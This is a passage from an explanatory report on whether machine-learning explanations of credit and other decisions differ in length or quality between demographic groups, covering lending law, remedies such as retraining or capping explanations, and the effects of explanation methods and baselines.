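Several laws already push lenders towards short explanations for everyone. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit have to give their reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, this duty is meant to make credit decisions transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states that disclosing more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

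The CFPB treats four reasons as a guideline but requires no specific number. Where a lender uses a credit scoring system, the CFPB forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If five factors count equally against an applicant, a lender that lists only four of them could break this rule. The reasons can be very brief. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, which keeps it easy to read but gives the applicant less to act on.

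The CFPB also accepts a method of choosing reasons that closely resembles SHAP. The lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the scoring system adds up points for each factor and the factors are independent, these shortfalls are the negative SHAP scores. A lender can therefore compute attributions for every factor and send only the largest few.

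A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does set a number. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries into the applicant's credit report. This list does not replace the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may receive both.

The guideline of four reasons was still in the CFPB's commentary in August 2026, after a major revision of Regulation B that year. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the revised regulation has not recognised disparate impact since 21 July 2026. Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another. An unintended sparsity gap would most naturally have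 fallen under that doctrine, so American applicants now have a weaker basis for challenging one. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

European law requires explanations to be concise but sets no numerical limit on their length. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people in her position are entitled to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The explanation must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", as quoted in the IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

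The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) limits both how short and how long an explanation can be. Under the ruling, handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough, but the explanation must still let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can challenge the decision. The court suggests that it may be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

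Article 86 of the AI Act is even vaguer. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" but sets no limit on their length. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main source where it covers the decision.

The status of Article 86 in late 2026 is also uncertain. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postpone the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that dates the amendments do not specifically address stay the same.

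The right already exists in law, but many applicants may have to wait for it, because Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and these are among the rules that were postponed. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank that keeps its current scoring system could stay outside Article 86 even after 2027.

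### Why a uniform cap is not parity

None of these provisions on length compares groups. They set a standard for each explanation, and a cap that meets it can even create a sparsity gap where none existed. If *C* is the length of an explanation before the bank applies a feature cap of *k*, the average length afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(C, k)] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(C \ge j)$$

where $P(C \ge j)$ is the share of the group whose explanations would have at least *j* features. The cap removes every difference beyond the *k*-th feature and leaves all the differences before it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of equal averages, that half of the men's explanations list one feature and half list seven, while every woman's lists four. A cap of four leaves the women's average at four but lowers the men's to 2.5, so a rule that treats everyone alike has produced a gap of 1.5 features.

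A cap limits how large the gap between groups can get. If every explanation lists one to four features, two groups' averages cannot differ by more than three. For many purposes that may be enough. If a loan officer can check three features per file and no explanation lists more than three, it does no harm if men's explanations average one feature and women's average three. If both groups averaged twelve, their explanations would be equal in length, but the officer would leave most of the features unchecked. Usability therefore supports a cap more directly than it supports equality. Equality has a separate benefit mainly when applicants compete for limited places or when, as in Veldanda's prompts, the length changes with the name alone.

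## The case for changing the model instead

Shortening an explanation does not change the decision. If a bank's model relies on five features for women and two for men, limiting explanations to two features makes them equally short, but the model still uses the other three to decide about women. It may be better to ask first whether the model should use those three. If it should not, the bank can change the model, and faithful explanations for women will then be shorter without leaving anything out.

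Changing the model makes sense only if the gap comes from the model and not from the explanation method. It also assumes that the model works differently for the two groups. That was not true of the two-out-of-five rule above, where the gap came from women's lower approval rate.

### Why a model may rely on more features for one group

There are three likely reasons why one group's explanations are less sparse. The outcome may really depend on more factors in that group, which is no reason to change the model. The model may use proxies or spurious features, or it may have fitted noise because the group has little data. The bank should correct these last two faults in the model, not in the explanations.

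Suppose most men who apply to the bank have one salaried job, so income and existing debt predict their repayment well. More of the women combine several part-time jobs, and their repayment also depends on how steady their hours are, what they pay for childcare and how much they have saved. A model with only two features would predict women's defaults less well, so women's longer explanations correctly describe a good model. The bank could still improve the model by adding a feature for having several jobs, if that is what matters. The model would then give longer explanations to anyone with several jobs, including men, and shorter ones to women with a single salary.

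A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership. A bank may delete sex from its data but keep career breaks, part-time work and the shops where applicants spend money. If the model uses all three to lower women's scores, even though they don't improve the prediction of default once income and debt are known, women's explanations gain three lines that describe a fault in the model. A spurious feature is linked to the outcome only by an accident of the training data, as when the branch that took an application predicts default only because it had a bad year. Cutting the lines about proxies and spurious features from the letter would hide the fault, as the cap did in Nancy's case.

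It can be hard to tell a proxy from a legitimate feature, since a career break may also affect future income. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test of whether a model's ranking still depends on a protected attribute among people who are alike in the features relevant to the task, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant. The length of an explanation doesn't reveal a proxy either. If a model uses postcode alone in place of income, debt and savings for one group, that group gets the shortest explanations even though its model is the worst.

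Noise is a danger mainly for small groups. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 men and 300 women, and 20 of its features have nothing to do with default. In a sample of *n* people, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and default is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.01 for the men and 0.06 for the women. If a flexible model fits the two groups separately and uses every feature whose correlation with default is larger than 0.05, it will use about eight of the irrelevant features for women and none for men. The women will then get longer explanations and worse predictions.

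The bank could then use a simpler model, fit both groups together or collect more records of women. To check whether noise is the cause, it could retrain the model on random resamples of the data and see whether the extra features change from one run to the next. The shortage of data also makes the gap hard to measure. Ferrara warns that in small groups, standard fairness measures often flag violations that are essentially noise.

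### Tests that compare explanations across groups

Some researchers use explanations as evidence about the model. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define Equal Treatment as the requirement that a model's feature attributions be statistically independent of group:

$$\mathcal{S}(f, X) \perp Z$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(f, X)$ is the full set of Shapley values for each applicant and *Z* is the protected attribute. If the requirement holds, nobody can do better than chance at guessing an applicant's group from the attribution scores.

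Equal Treatment is stricter than equal outcomes, also called demographic parity, which requires only that the model's output be independent of group. The Shapley values add up to the output minus a constant, so if they contain no information about group, neither does the output. But the output can be independent of group even when the Shapley values are not, because contributions can cancel. Suppose a bank's score adds income and savings, and men tend to have high incomes and low savings while women tend to have the opposite. Scores can have the same distribution in both groups even though income raises most men's scores and savings raise most women's.

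A model that satisfies Equal Treatment also has no sparsity gap in its Shapley-value explanations. The number of scores above a threshold depends only on the scores, so if the scores are independent of group, so is their number. A model without a sparsity gap can still violate Equal Treatment, as in the bank example with income and savings if everyone's explanation lists both features.

Mougan and colleagues test a model by training a second one, the inspector, to guess people's group from their attributions. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In US census data on income, the AUC was 0.62 between White and Black people and 0.80 between Asian people and those in the "Other" category. Between randomly assigned groups, it was 0.50. Attributions sometimes differed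 between groups even when the model's outputs did not. When the model predicted whether people had a long commute, an inspector that used only its outputs scored 0.50 between Asian and Black people, while one that used attributions scored 0.68.

Failing this test does not prove a model is at fault. Shapley values depend on how far a person's features are from the average, so attributions can differ whenever the groups differ in a feature the model uses. The bank that adds income and savings applies one formula to everyone and still fails. Mougan and colleagues call education a "highly discriminatory proxy" in the income data, but education may also be a legitimate predictor of income, and the inspector cannot separate these two roles.

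*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) builds a comparison of this kind into training. The method explains each prediction twice with Integrated Gradients, using as baselines the average member of each group among people with the same true outcome. For a woman who repaid her loan, the baselines are the average woman who repaid and the average man who repaid. The method scales both sets of scores to the same overall size and measures the distance between them. The training objective penalizes this distance, called the explanation disparity, along with wrong predictions and unequal error rates.

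The table compares ordinary training with this method on four datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Florida, and Adult contains US census records. F1 is an accuracy measure that balances missed positive cases against false alarms.

| Data | Explanation disparity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
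| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

The method barely reduced accuracy, but Popoola and Sheppard estimate that it multiplies training time by the number of attribution steps, typically 8 or 16. The improvement on COMPAS is uncertain because, in a separate experiment on the same data, a model they trained for prediction alone had a disparity of only 0.030.

They also tested whether models with equal error rates have similar explanations across groups. Equalised odds requires a model to have the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. Across 140 trained models, departures from equalised odds explained only 5.9% of the variance in explanation disparity. The correlation was 0.38 on the German credit dataset and about zero on Adult. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model with equal error rates also uses features in the same way for both groups.

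This penalty does not count features, so it might leave a sparsity gap in place. It also does not distinguish proxies from legitimate features. In a linear model, switching baselines changes a feature's score by the feature's weight times the difference between the two group averages. The penalty therefore discourages reliance on any feature whose average differs between groups, which could include income.

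*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of different counterfactual explanations needed to cover all of each group, which is closer to a measure of length. If three standard pieces of advice suit all refused men but refused women need nine, decisions about women are harder to summarise, even if each piece of advice names only one feature.

### Choosing a model with short explanations

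A bank may be able to shorten faithful explanations without giving up much accuracy, because many different models often predict almost equally well. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, L(h^*) \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the type of model the bank is considering, *L* is the error rate, $h^*$ is the model with the lowest error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 10.5% of cases. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents the first method for listing the complete set for small decision trees on real data, so that users can choose among the trees. A bank could use the list to find a tree with shorter explanations for women.

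Cynthia Rudin's research group at Duke University instead trains models to have short explanations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure length with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which compares an applicant with a reference applicant who has typical values and a favourable prediction. It comes in two main versions:

- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the refused applicant's features that must change to the reference values for the decision to become an approval.
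- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference applicant's features that must change to the refused applicant's values for the decision to become a refusal.

In their example, a renter with a high-school education asks for more than $10,000. The reference applicant has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and asks for $5,000 to $10,000. Raising the reference applicant's request above $10,000 is enough to cause a refusal, so SEV⁺ is 1. The renter would need to ask for a smaller loan and have either a mortgage or a bachelor's degree to be approved, so SEV⁻ is 2.

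Ordinary models often have low SEVs already. On the German credit data, four types of model averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for SEV⁺ and between 1.29 and 1.74 for SEV⁻, although three of them used up to all 20 features. Sun and colleagues added penalties to the training objective. The SEV⁻ penalty applies to each person whose unfavourable prediction can't be reversed by changing a single feature. On the Adult data, training with these penalties reduced every explanation to one feature with negligible loss of accuracy. This leaves no gap between groups and makes nobody's explanation longer.

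Accuracy fell more on COMPAS, from 0.68 to 0.65, when Sun and colleagues kept sex and age out of the explanations. Average explanation length fell from 3.20 features to 1.28, and the share of people for whom no explanation existed fell from 34% to 3%. These are averages over everyone, so they do not show whether lengths or accuracy changed equally for men and women.

A model with a low SEV can also have long feature attributions. The linear models trained for short explanations on the Adult data still gave weight to every feature, so their SHAP explanations could list many. An SEV⁺ of 1 is also weaker than a one-feature sufficient reason, because it holds the other features at their reference values instead of letting them vary. The choice of reference matters too, since one typical applicant may resemble men more than women. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) allows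 more flexible references, including ones based on clusters of data.

### Retraining to equalise recourse

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* that equal recourse requires changing the model. People can always choose the easiest route to approval, even if the bank recommends a harder one. Recommending harder changes, as Artelt and Hammer's later method does, therefore cannot equalise what people actually have to do, but moving the decision boundary can.

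Gupta and colleagues define a refused applicant's recourse as the distance to the nearest point that the model would approve. They average this distance over the refused members of each group and penalise the difference between groups during training. For black-box models, they estimate the distances with LIME, then retrain with less weight on refused applicants who are far from the decision boundary, so the boundary can move towards them.

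Their results for men and women in the German credit data show how far the gap in average distance shrank.

| Model | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 80% | 0% |
| Polynomial support vector machine | 91% | 23% |
| Random forest | 64% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | 8% | 53% |
| AdaBoost | 37% | 60% |

The support vector machines lost at most 1% of their accuracy. Most of the black-box models' losses were 2% or less, but accuracy fell by about 7% on another credit dataset, where the groups were people under 35 and everyone else. A bank should also check such methods on new applicants, because the linear support vector machine's 80% reduction on the training data disappeared on the test data.

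Repeated retraining can make the advice unreliable. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates the method of Gupta and colleagues over time. At the start of one run, people who had been refused needed to raise one feature. Fifteen steps later, they needed to lower both features, so anyone who had followed the early advice had moved in the wrong direction.

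As with Artelt and Hammer's costs, equal distance from the boundary does not mean explanations of equal length. In a linear model where equal changes to any feature count equally toward distance, the shortest straight route to approval changes every feature with nonzero weight. An applicant just below the boundary and one far below it would both have to change all of these features, though the second would have to change them more.

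### When only some people get an interpretable decision

A hybrid interpretable model uses simple rules for some people and a black-box model for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji et al., 2026) gives an example that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Three rules based on age and prior crimes cover some defendants, and a random forest makes the predictions for the others. One rule predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, and the rule itself fully explains that prediction. None of the rules covers anyone under 24, so predictions for those defendants always come from the random forest.

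Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality by the share of each group that the rules cover, $IC_p$, and subtract the lowest share from the highest:

$$\text{ICD} = \max_p IC_p - \min_p IC_p$$

They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods on COMPAS and two sets of US census data. Among the models with near-best accuracy, they compared the share of people the rules covered in each age, gender and racial group. The difference in coverage between groups was substantial in nearly all settings and came close to 1.0 in several, meaning the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. With one of the methods on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups. Differences tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all people.

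The remedy was to limit the difference in coverage between groups. Two of the methods search through possible rule lists, and the modified versions reject any list that exceeds the limit. A limit of five percentage points also greatly reduced the differences in new data, with little effect on accuracy and at most a few extra rules. On COMPAS, accuracy stayed stable even with a limit of one percentage point between men and women. However, the limit did not make individual assignments less arbitrary. Whether a person received an interpretable decision still often depended on which of several equally accurate models was in use.

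These experiments measure access to simple rules, not the length of feature lists. Still, a defendant covered by the rules can read an explanation with at most two conditions, while other defendants depend on a black-box model's feature attributions. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave the question of whether greater coverage improves understanding to future user studies.

### The cost to the group with longer explanations

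Changing the model can harm the people it is meant to help. Consider again the bank whose score was $3x_1 + 2x_2$ for group A and $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ for group B, and suppose that applicants really do repay exactly when their group's score is above zero. If the bank may not rely on different features for different groups, it needs one formula for everyone. When group A makes up 80% of the data, the formula that fits best by least squares is

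$$2.6x_1 + 1.8x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.2x_4 + 0.2x_5$$

If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the sparsity gap disappears. But the bank now predicts repayment correctly for 96% of group A and only 75% of group B, whereas separate formulas would have been right every time. The bank refuses some members of group B who would have repaid and lends to others who cannot repay.

This objection is strongest where the outcome really depends on more factors in one group. Where the extra features are noise, removing them makes predictions about that group more accurate. Some proxies can also be removed without losing accuracy, but others improve it, and the bank has to decide whether the gain justifies using them.

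Gupta and colleagues reject a related complaint, that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because it assumes the original standard was correct. If past loan officers wrongly marked women as bad risks, a new model may look less accurate partly because it no longer repeats their mistakes. This argument does not apply to the example of groups A and B, where the separate formulas were correct.

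A small group can also lose a lot of accuracy even if the overall loss is small. If women are 10% of applicants, a rise in the overall error rate from 10% to 10.5% could mean that women's error rate rose from 10% to 15% while men's stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues, Popoola and Sheppard, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues report small losses for all people combined, which does not rule this out. Before replacing its model, a bank should compare the old and new error rates for each group. If the new model is clearly worse for women, they would probably be better off with the old one and a longer letter.

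## Do measured differences come from the model or from the explanation method?

If a bank finds that women receive longer explanations than men, it needs to know why before it chooses a remedy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes group differences in explanation quality to either bias in the model or the assumptions of the explanation method. The applicants' data can also cause differences, because people scored with the same weights can still receive explanations of different lengths.

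### Gaps in models that treat everyone alike

Dai and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of three datasets and explained the predictions with six methods: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input) and MAPLE (which uses a random forest to fit a local linear surrogate). Each combination of dataset, model and method gave one of the 36 comparisons of length, at the threshold of 0.01 and over five random splits.

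They report significant sparsity gaps in 11 of the 36, six for logistic regression and five for neural networks. However, their table of p-values has 12 entries below 0.05. The uncounted one is for SHAP and logistic regression on the Student Performance data, where p is 0.016. With five averages per group, that is the second-smallest value the exact test can give. It means that the same group has the higher average in 24 of the 25 possible pairings between the groups, so the omission looks like an oversight.

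Dai and colleagues did not correct for running 36 tests. Bonferroni, the strictest common correction, divides the 5% level by 36, so a gap would need a p-value of 0.0014 or lower. With five splits, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.008, so no gap in the study could have passed. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Veldanda used, is less strict. It compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/36, so results of 0.008 would pass if at least six of the 36 were that low. The study is therefore weak evidence for any single gap. It is better evidence that some of the gaps are real, because the table has twelve significant results and chance alone would produce about two. This comparison is rough because all six methods explain the same people, so a fluke in one dataset can show up under several methods.

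For logistic regression, Integrated Gradients gives a significant sparsity gap in all three datasets, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad give none. The other four gaps come from LIME, SHAP and MAPLE. A logistic regression uses the same weights for everyone, so a more complex boundary for one group cannot explain these gaps, though this is an inference from the table that Dai and colleagues did not test. If complex boundaries were the main cause of sparsity gaps, one would also expect more gaps in the neural networks than in logistic regression. The neural networks had five and logistic regression had seven, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

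### How one set of weights gives two lengths

The formulas show how this can happen. For a logistic regression with weights $\beta_i$, the integral in Integrated Gradients has an exact solution:

$$IG_i(x) = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\,\frac{\beta_i (x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j \beta_j (x_j - x'_j)}$$

The method takes the whole change in probability between the baseline and the applicant, and divides it in proportion to each feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. The plain gradient of the probability is

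$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)\big(1 - f(x)\big)\,\beta_i$$

which does not contain the distance from the baseline. Its scores stand in the same proportions to one another for every applicant, and only their overall size varies.

Suppose a bank's model adds up four features, each with a weight of 0.5, and an explanation lists every feature whose contribution to this sum is larger than 0.1. One applicant is 2 units from the baseline on the first feature and 0.1 on the other three. Another is 0.5 units away on all four. Their contributions are

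- first applicant: (1.00, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), which makes a list of one feature;
- second applicant: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which makes a list of four.

If men tend to resemble the first applicant and women the second, the bank will find a sparsity gap of about three features. The gap disappears if the bank uses sensitivity instead, because a small change in any feature moves either applicant's score at a rate of 0.5, so both lists have four features.

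Both answers are correct. An officer who wants to know why the first applicant's score is unusual should learn that one feature accounts for nearly all of it. An officer who wants to know what would happen if the bank corrected an entry in the file should learn that all four features matter equally. But the bank would be wrong to conclude from the gap in contributions that its model uses a more complicated rule for women.

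This account fits Dai and colleagues' results for plain gradients on logistic regression, where the p-values were 0.690, 0.841 and 0.158. Their SmoothGrad results are harder to interpret because the p-value is exactly 1.0 in every comparison. This would happen if everyone had the same count, for instance because every score exceeded 0.01 or none did. In that case, the measure could not have detected a gap.

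### Threshold, scale, baseline and correlation

Small changes to the measurement can remove the gap between the two applicants above or reverse it.

| Measurement | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions above 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Contributions above 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| Contributions above 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.1, all scores three times as large | 4 | 4 |
| Threshold 0.1, second applicant's values as the baseline | 4 | 0 |
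| Sensitivities above 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

When a bank explains the predicted probability instead of the underlying sum, the scale of the plain gradient varies between applicants. The gradient includes the factor $f(x)(1-f(x))$, which is 0.25 for an applicant whose probability is 50% but only about 0.01 for one at 99%. A feature with a weight of 0.5 then scores 0.125 for the first applicant and about 0.005 for the second, which is below Dai and colleagues' threshold. Plain gradients can therefore give a sparsity gap in a logistic regression if the model is more confident about one group. Their Gini index would not differ, because the features' scores stay in the same proportions for everyone. In a neural network the Gini index could differ, and a difference between groups would be a sign that the model's sensitivities really vary between them.

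The usual baseline is the average applicant, which tends to make explanations longer for minority groups. Suppose women are 20% of applicants and their average on some feature is 0.5 below men's. The overall average is then 0.4 from the women's average and only 0.1 from the men's. If the feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 0.20 in absolute value to the average woman's score and 0.05 to the average man's. With a threshold of 0.1, the feature appears only in the woman's explanation. If women were 80% of applicants, it would appear only in the man's explanation.

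When features are correlated, an explanation can include features the model never uses. Suppose the output is 0.5 times income, and the data also contain rent, which the model ignores but which has a correlation of 0.9 with income. The form of SHAP given earlier uses the expected output given the known features, so rent gets a score because it helps predict income. If both features are standardised and the data are normally distributed, an applicant whose rent is one standard deviation above average gets a rent score of 0.225, which passes a threshold of 0.1. Versions of SHAP that fill in missing features independently of the known ones give rent a score of zero. A group whose rents are further from average could therefore have longer explanations with the first version but not with the others.

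How the data are encoded also matters. Software often turns a category such as housing into several yes-or-no columns, and a simple count treats each column as a feature. If 70% of applicants own their home, 20% rent and 10% live rent-free, a person who lives rent-free is 0.9 from the average on one column and 0.7 on another. An owner is at most 0.3 from the average on any column. With weights of 0.2 in size, housing adds two lines to the rent-free applicant's explanation and none to the owner's. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) warns that encoding "matters more than it appears". It compares methods that describe a feature's effect as a curve, and it drops every dataset in which more than 60% of the columns are binary after encoding, because such data cannot distinguish those methods. The dropped datasets include the German credit data, which is often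 used in fairness research.

LIME has its own weakness when one outcome is rare. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* explains that a model trained mostly on negative cases will predict the negative outcome for most of LIME's altered copies. The surrogate then learns mainly about negative predictions and may miss what drives a positive one. If a bank refuses most women and about half of men, LIME could have this problem more often with women. Women's feature scores might shrink and their lists of features become shorter without any change in how the model uses those features.

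### Sentence pairs that differ only in gender

Men and women in a credit dataset differ in many ways besides sex, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a gap. Dhaini and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of sentences that are identical except for words that signal gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and "He is cynically false about his childhood". Their GECO data contain 1,610 such pairs, and the model has to identify the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. Their Stereotypes data contain 1,675 pairs, and the model has to decide whether the sentence expresses a stereotype. They also turned the COMPAS records into text, but the 4,997 men and 1,175 women in those records are not matched.

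They fine-tuned five language models, from TinyBERT with 14 million parameters to RoBERTa-large with 355 million, all far smaller than the chatbots of 2026. They explained the outputs with LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and with versions of the last two that multiply the scores by the input. Their count is the share of words whose score has an absolute value of at least 0.1. The table shows how often the groups differed over five runs of each combination, and how often the difference was also considerable (Cohen's *d* of at least 0.2).

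| Data | Count: significant | Count: considerable | Gini index: significant | Gini index: considerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | 49.5% | 42% | 70% | 53% |
| Stereotypes | 40% | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| COMPAS | 57% | 27% | 65% | 38% |

Some differences were very large. For TinyBERT and SHAP on the whole-sentence version of GECO, the average *d* was about 2 in absolute value for both measures. (The column headings in the effect-size appendix appear to be out of order, but the number of significant runs identifies the right columns.) If lengths are normally distributed, a *d* of 2 means that a random sentence from the gender with longer explanations on average has a longer explanation than a random sentence from the other gender about 92% of the time. On GECO, male sentences generally had the longer explanations.

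The rates for Stereotypes rest on less evidence than they seem to. For TinyBERT and FairBERTa (a version of BERT trained on text with altered gender words), the effect sizes for length and fidelity had a standard deviation of 0.00 across the five runs, so the repeated runs added little evidence beyond the first.

The results for RoBERTa on GECO show most clearly that the method matters. The four gradient-based methods gave a significant gap in count or Gini index in 8 of 80 tests, while LIME and SHAP gave one in 39 of 40. The model and the sentences were the same, so the difference came from the method. It can't be explained by the overall size of the scores, because the Gini index ignores size and still showed gaps in only 5 of 40 tests for the gradient-based methods but in all 20 for LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP, which remove or replace words and measure how the model's output changes,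 could still be picking up real contributions that gradients miss.

With BERT, whether a significant gap appeared depended on the measure of length. On GECO, its plain gradients gave a significant gap in the Gini index in 9 of 10 runs, but in the count in none. A bank that used only the count would have missed the gap in the Gini index.

The model also contributes to the measured differences. Dhaini and colleagues found that the fidelity gaps for a given model often had the same direction whichever explanation method they used. They take this as a sign that the model has more influence than the method on which gender gets worse explanations. They also suggest that larger models may have fewer gaps, citing RoBERTa's results on COMPAS among others. But their accuracy figures show that RoBERTa predicted the same outcome for every defendant in that dataset, so it had learned nothing about the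 task, and its results there are weak evidence about how model size affects explanations.

### Does balanced training data clear the model?

Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone to rule out the influence of biased text that the models had seen earlier. GECO is balanced, meaning that its male and female sentences are indistinguishable once the gender words are masked. The gaps persisted, and significant gaps in the count became more common, rising from 45% of runs for the ordinary versions of the two models to 76% for those trained from scratch. Dhaini and colleagues conclude in one place that the explanation methods are the main influence on the gaps, and in another, more cautiously, that the methods can contribute.

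The experiment supports only the cautious version. It shows that a gap can arise without biased pretraining, but the new models may still treat the two genders differently, because a model can learn an asymmetric rule from balanced data. Suppose a model starts every sentence at a score of −2, adds 4 if the sentence contains a male word, and answers "male" when the total is positive. Every male sentence scores +2 and every female sentence −2, so the model is always right and is 88% confident in both cases. But deleting "he" reverses its answer, while deleting "she" changes nothing, because "female" is the default. If the baseline is an empty sentence, a faithful list of contributions has one word for the male sentence and none for the female one.

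This model would pass the bias checks that Dhaini and colleagues ran, which compare accuracy and confidence between the genders, but the gap would still come from the model. English is also not quite symmetrical, since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a model has to learn more male pronouns than female ones. This might help explain why the gaps in the models trained from scratch mostly ran in the same direction as before. A stronger test would replace the gender words with invented ones and assign them to the two classes at random. If the gap still always followed the same class, something other than the words would have to explain it.

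Van den Bulck and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause in their study of prose explanations, because they disclosed, withheld or altered the person's protected attributes and left the rest of the input unchanged. Withholding the attributes removed most of the group differences in how often the explanations mentioned features outside the top three, so those differences came from the attributes. For instance, non-white applicants received more assurances that the decision had not discriminated against them, and these replaced mentions of further features. The remaining differences reflected the applicants' data, as the language models tended to mention a minor feature when its value was favourable. Withholding the protected attributes did not remove the gaps in fidelity, and altering the attributes hardly affected those gaps, so a remedy that works for length can leave fidelity unchanged.

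### When the data make one method work worse for a group

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used one explanation method, LIME, throughout and varied the data. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom LIME's surrogate predicts the same outcome as the model. Every explanation used all the available features, so sparsity could not differ between groups, and the results are only indirect evidence about explanation length. They show that the same method can describe the same kind of model well for one group and badly for another.

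One study simulated 20,000 people with a sensitive attribute *A*, two features *L* and *C*, and a yes-or-no outcome, then introduced four problems one at a time. The largest fidelity gaps all occurred with neural networks.

| Problem in the data | Largest fidelity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Few members of one group in the training data | 1.6 |
| Part of one group's range missing from the training data | 4.5 |
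| Different link between a feature and the outcome in each group | 27.6 |
| A relevant feature left out of the model | 1.6 |

The 27.6-point gap was measured on the network trained without *A*. When the network had *A* as an input, the gap in the same setting was 5.9 points, and for logistic regression it was at most 0.6. In this setting, *L* has a weight of +0.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other. The average of *L* also differs between the groups, so a network without *A* can partly infer group membership from *L* and *C* and switch rules accordingly. That probably puts a sharp bend in its output, which LIME's linear surrogate cannot fit. Logistic regression has no such bend, so LIME describes it almost equally well for both groups, even though the model predicts one group's outcomes worse.

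Missing data had a smaller effect, but a bank could correct it more easily. When the training data covered only 20% of one group's range on *L*, the gap for the network that used *A* was 4.5 points. With full coverage, the gap fell to 0.2 points. Mhasawade and colleagues report that covering about 60% of the range also reduced the gaps considerably.

The pattern in the simulation was reversed in the Adult census data, where the link between working hours and income differs between men and women. The network's fidelity gap was 7.8 points when it used sex and 6.7 when it did not. So a bank cannot assume that withholding sex from its model will widen or narrow the gap. It is also unclear whether the same conditions lengthen one group's explanations. A surrogate that fits badly might spread its weight over more features, but it might also give all of them scores near zero.

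### Models whose reliance is known

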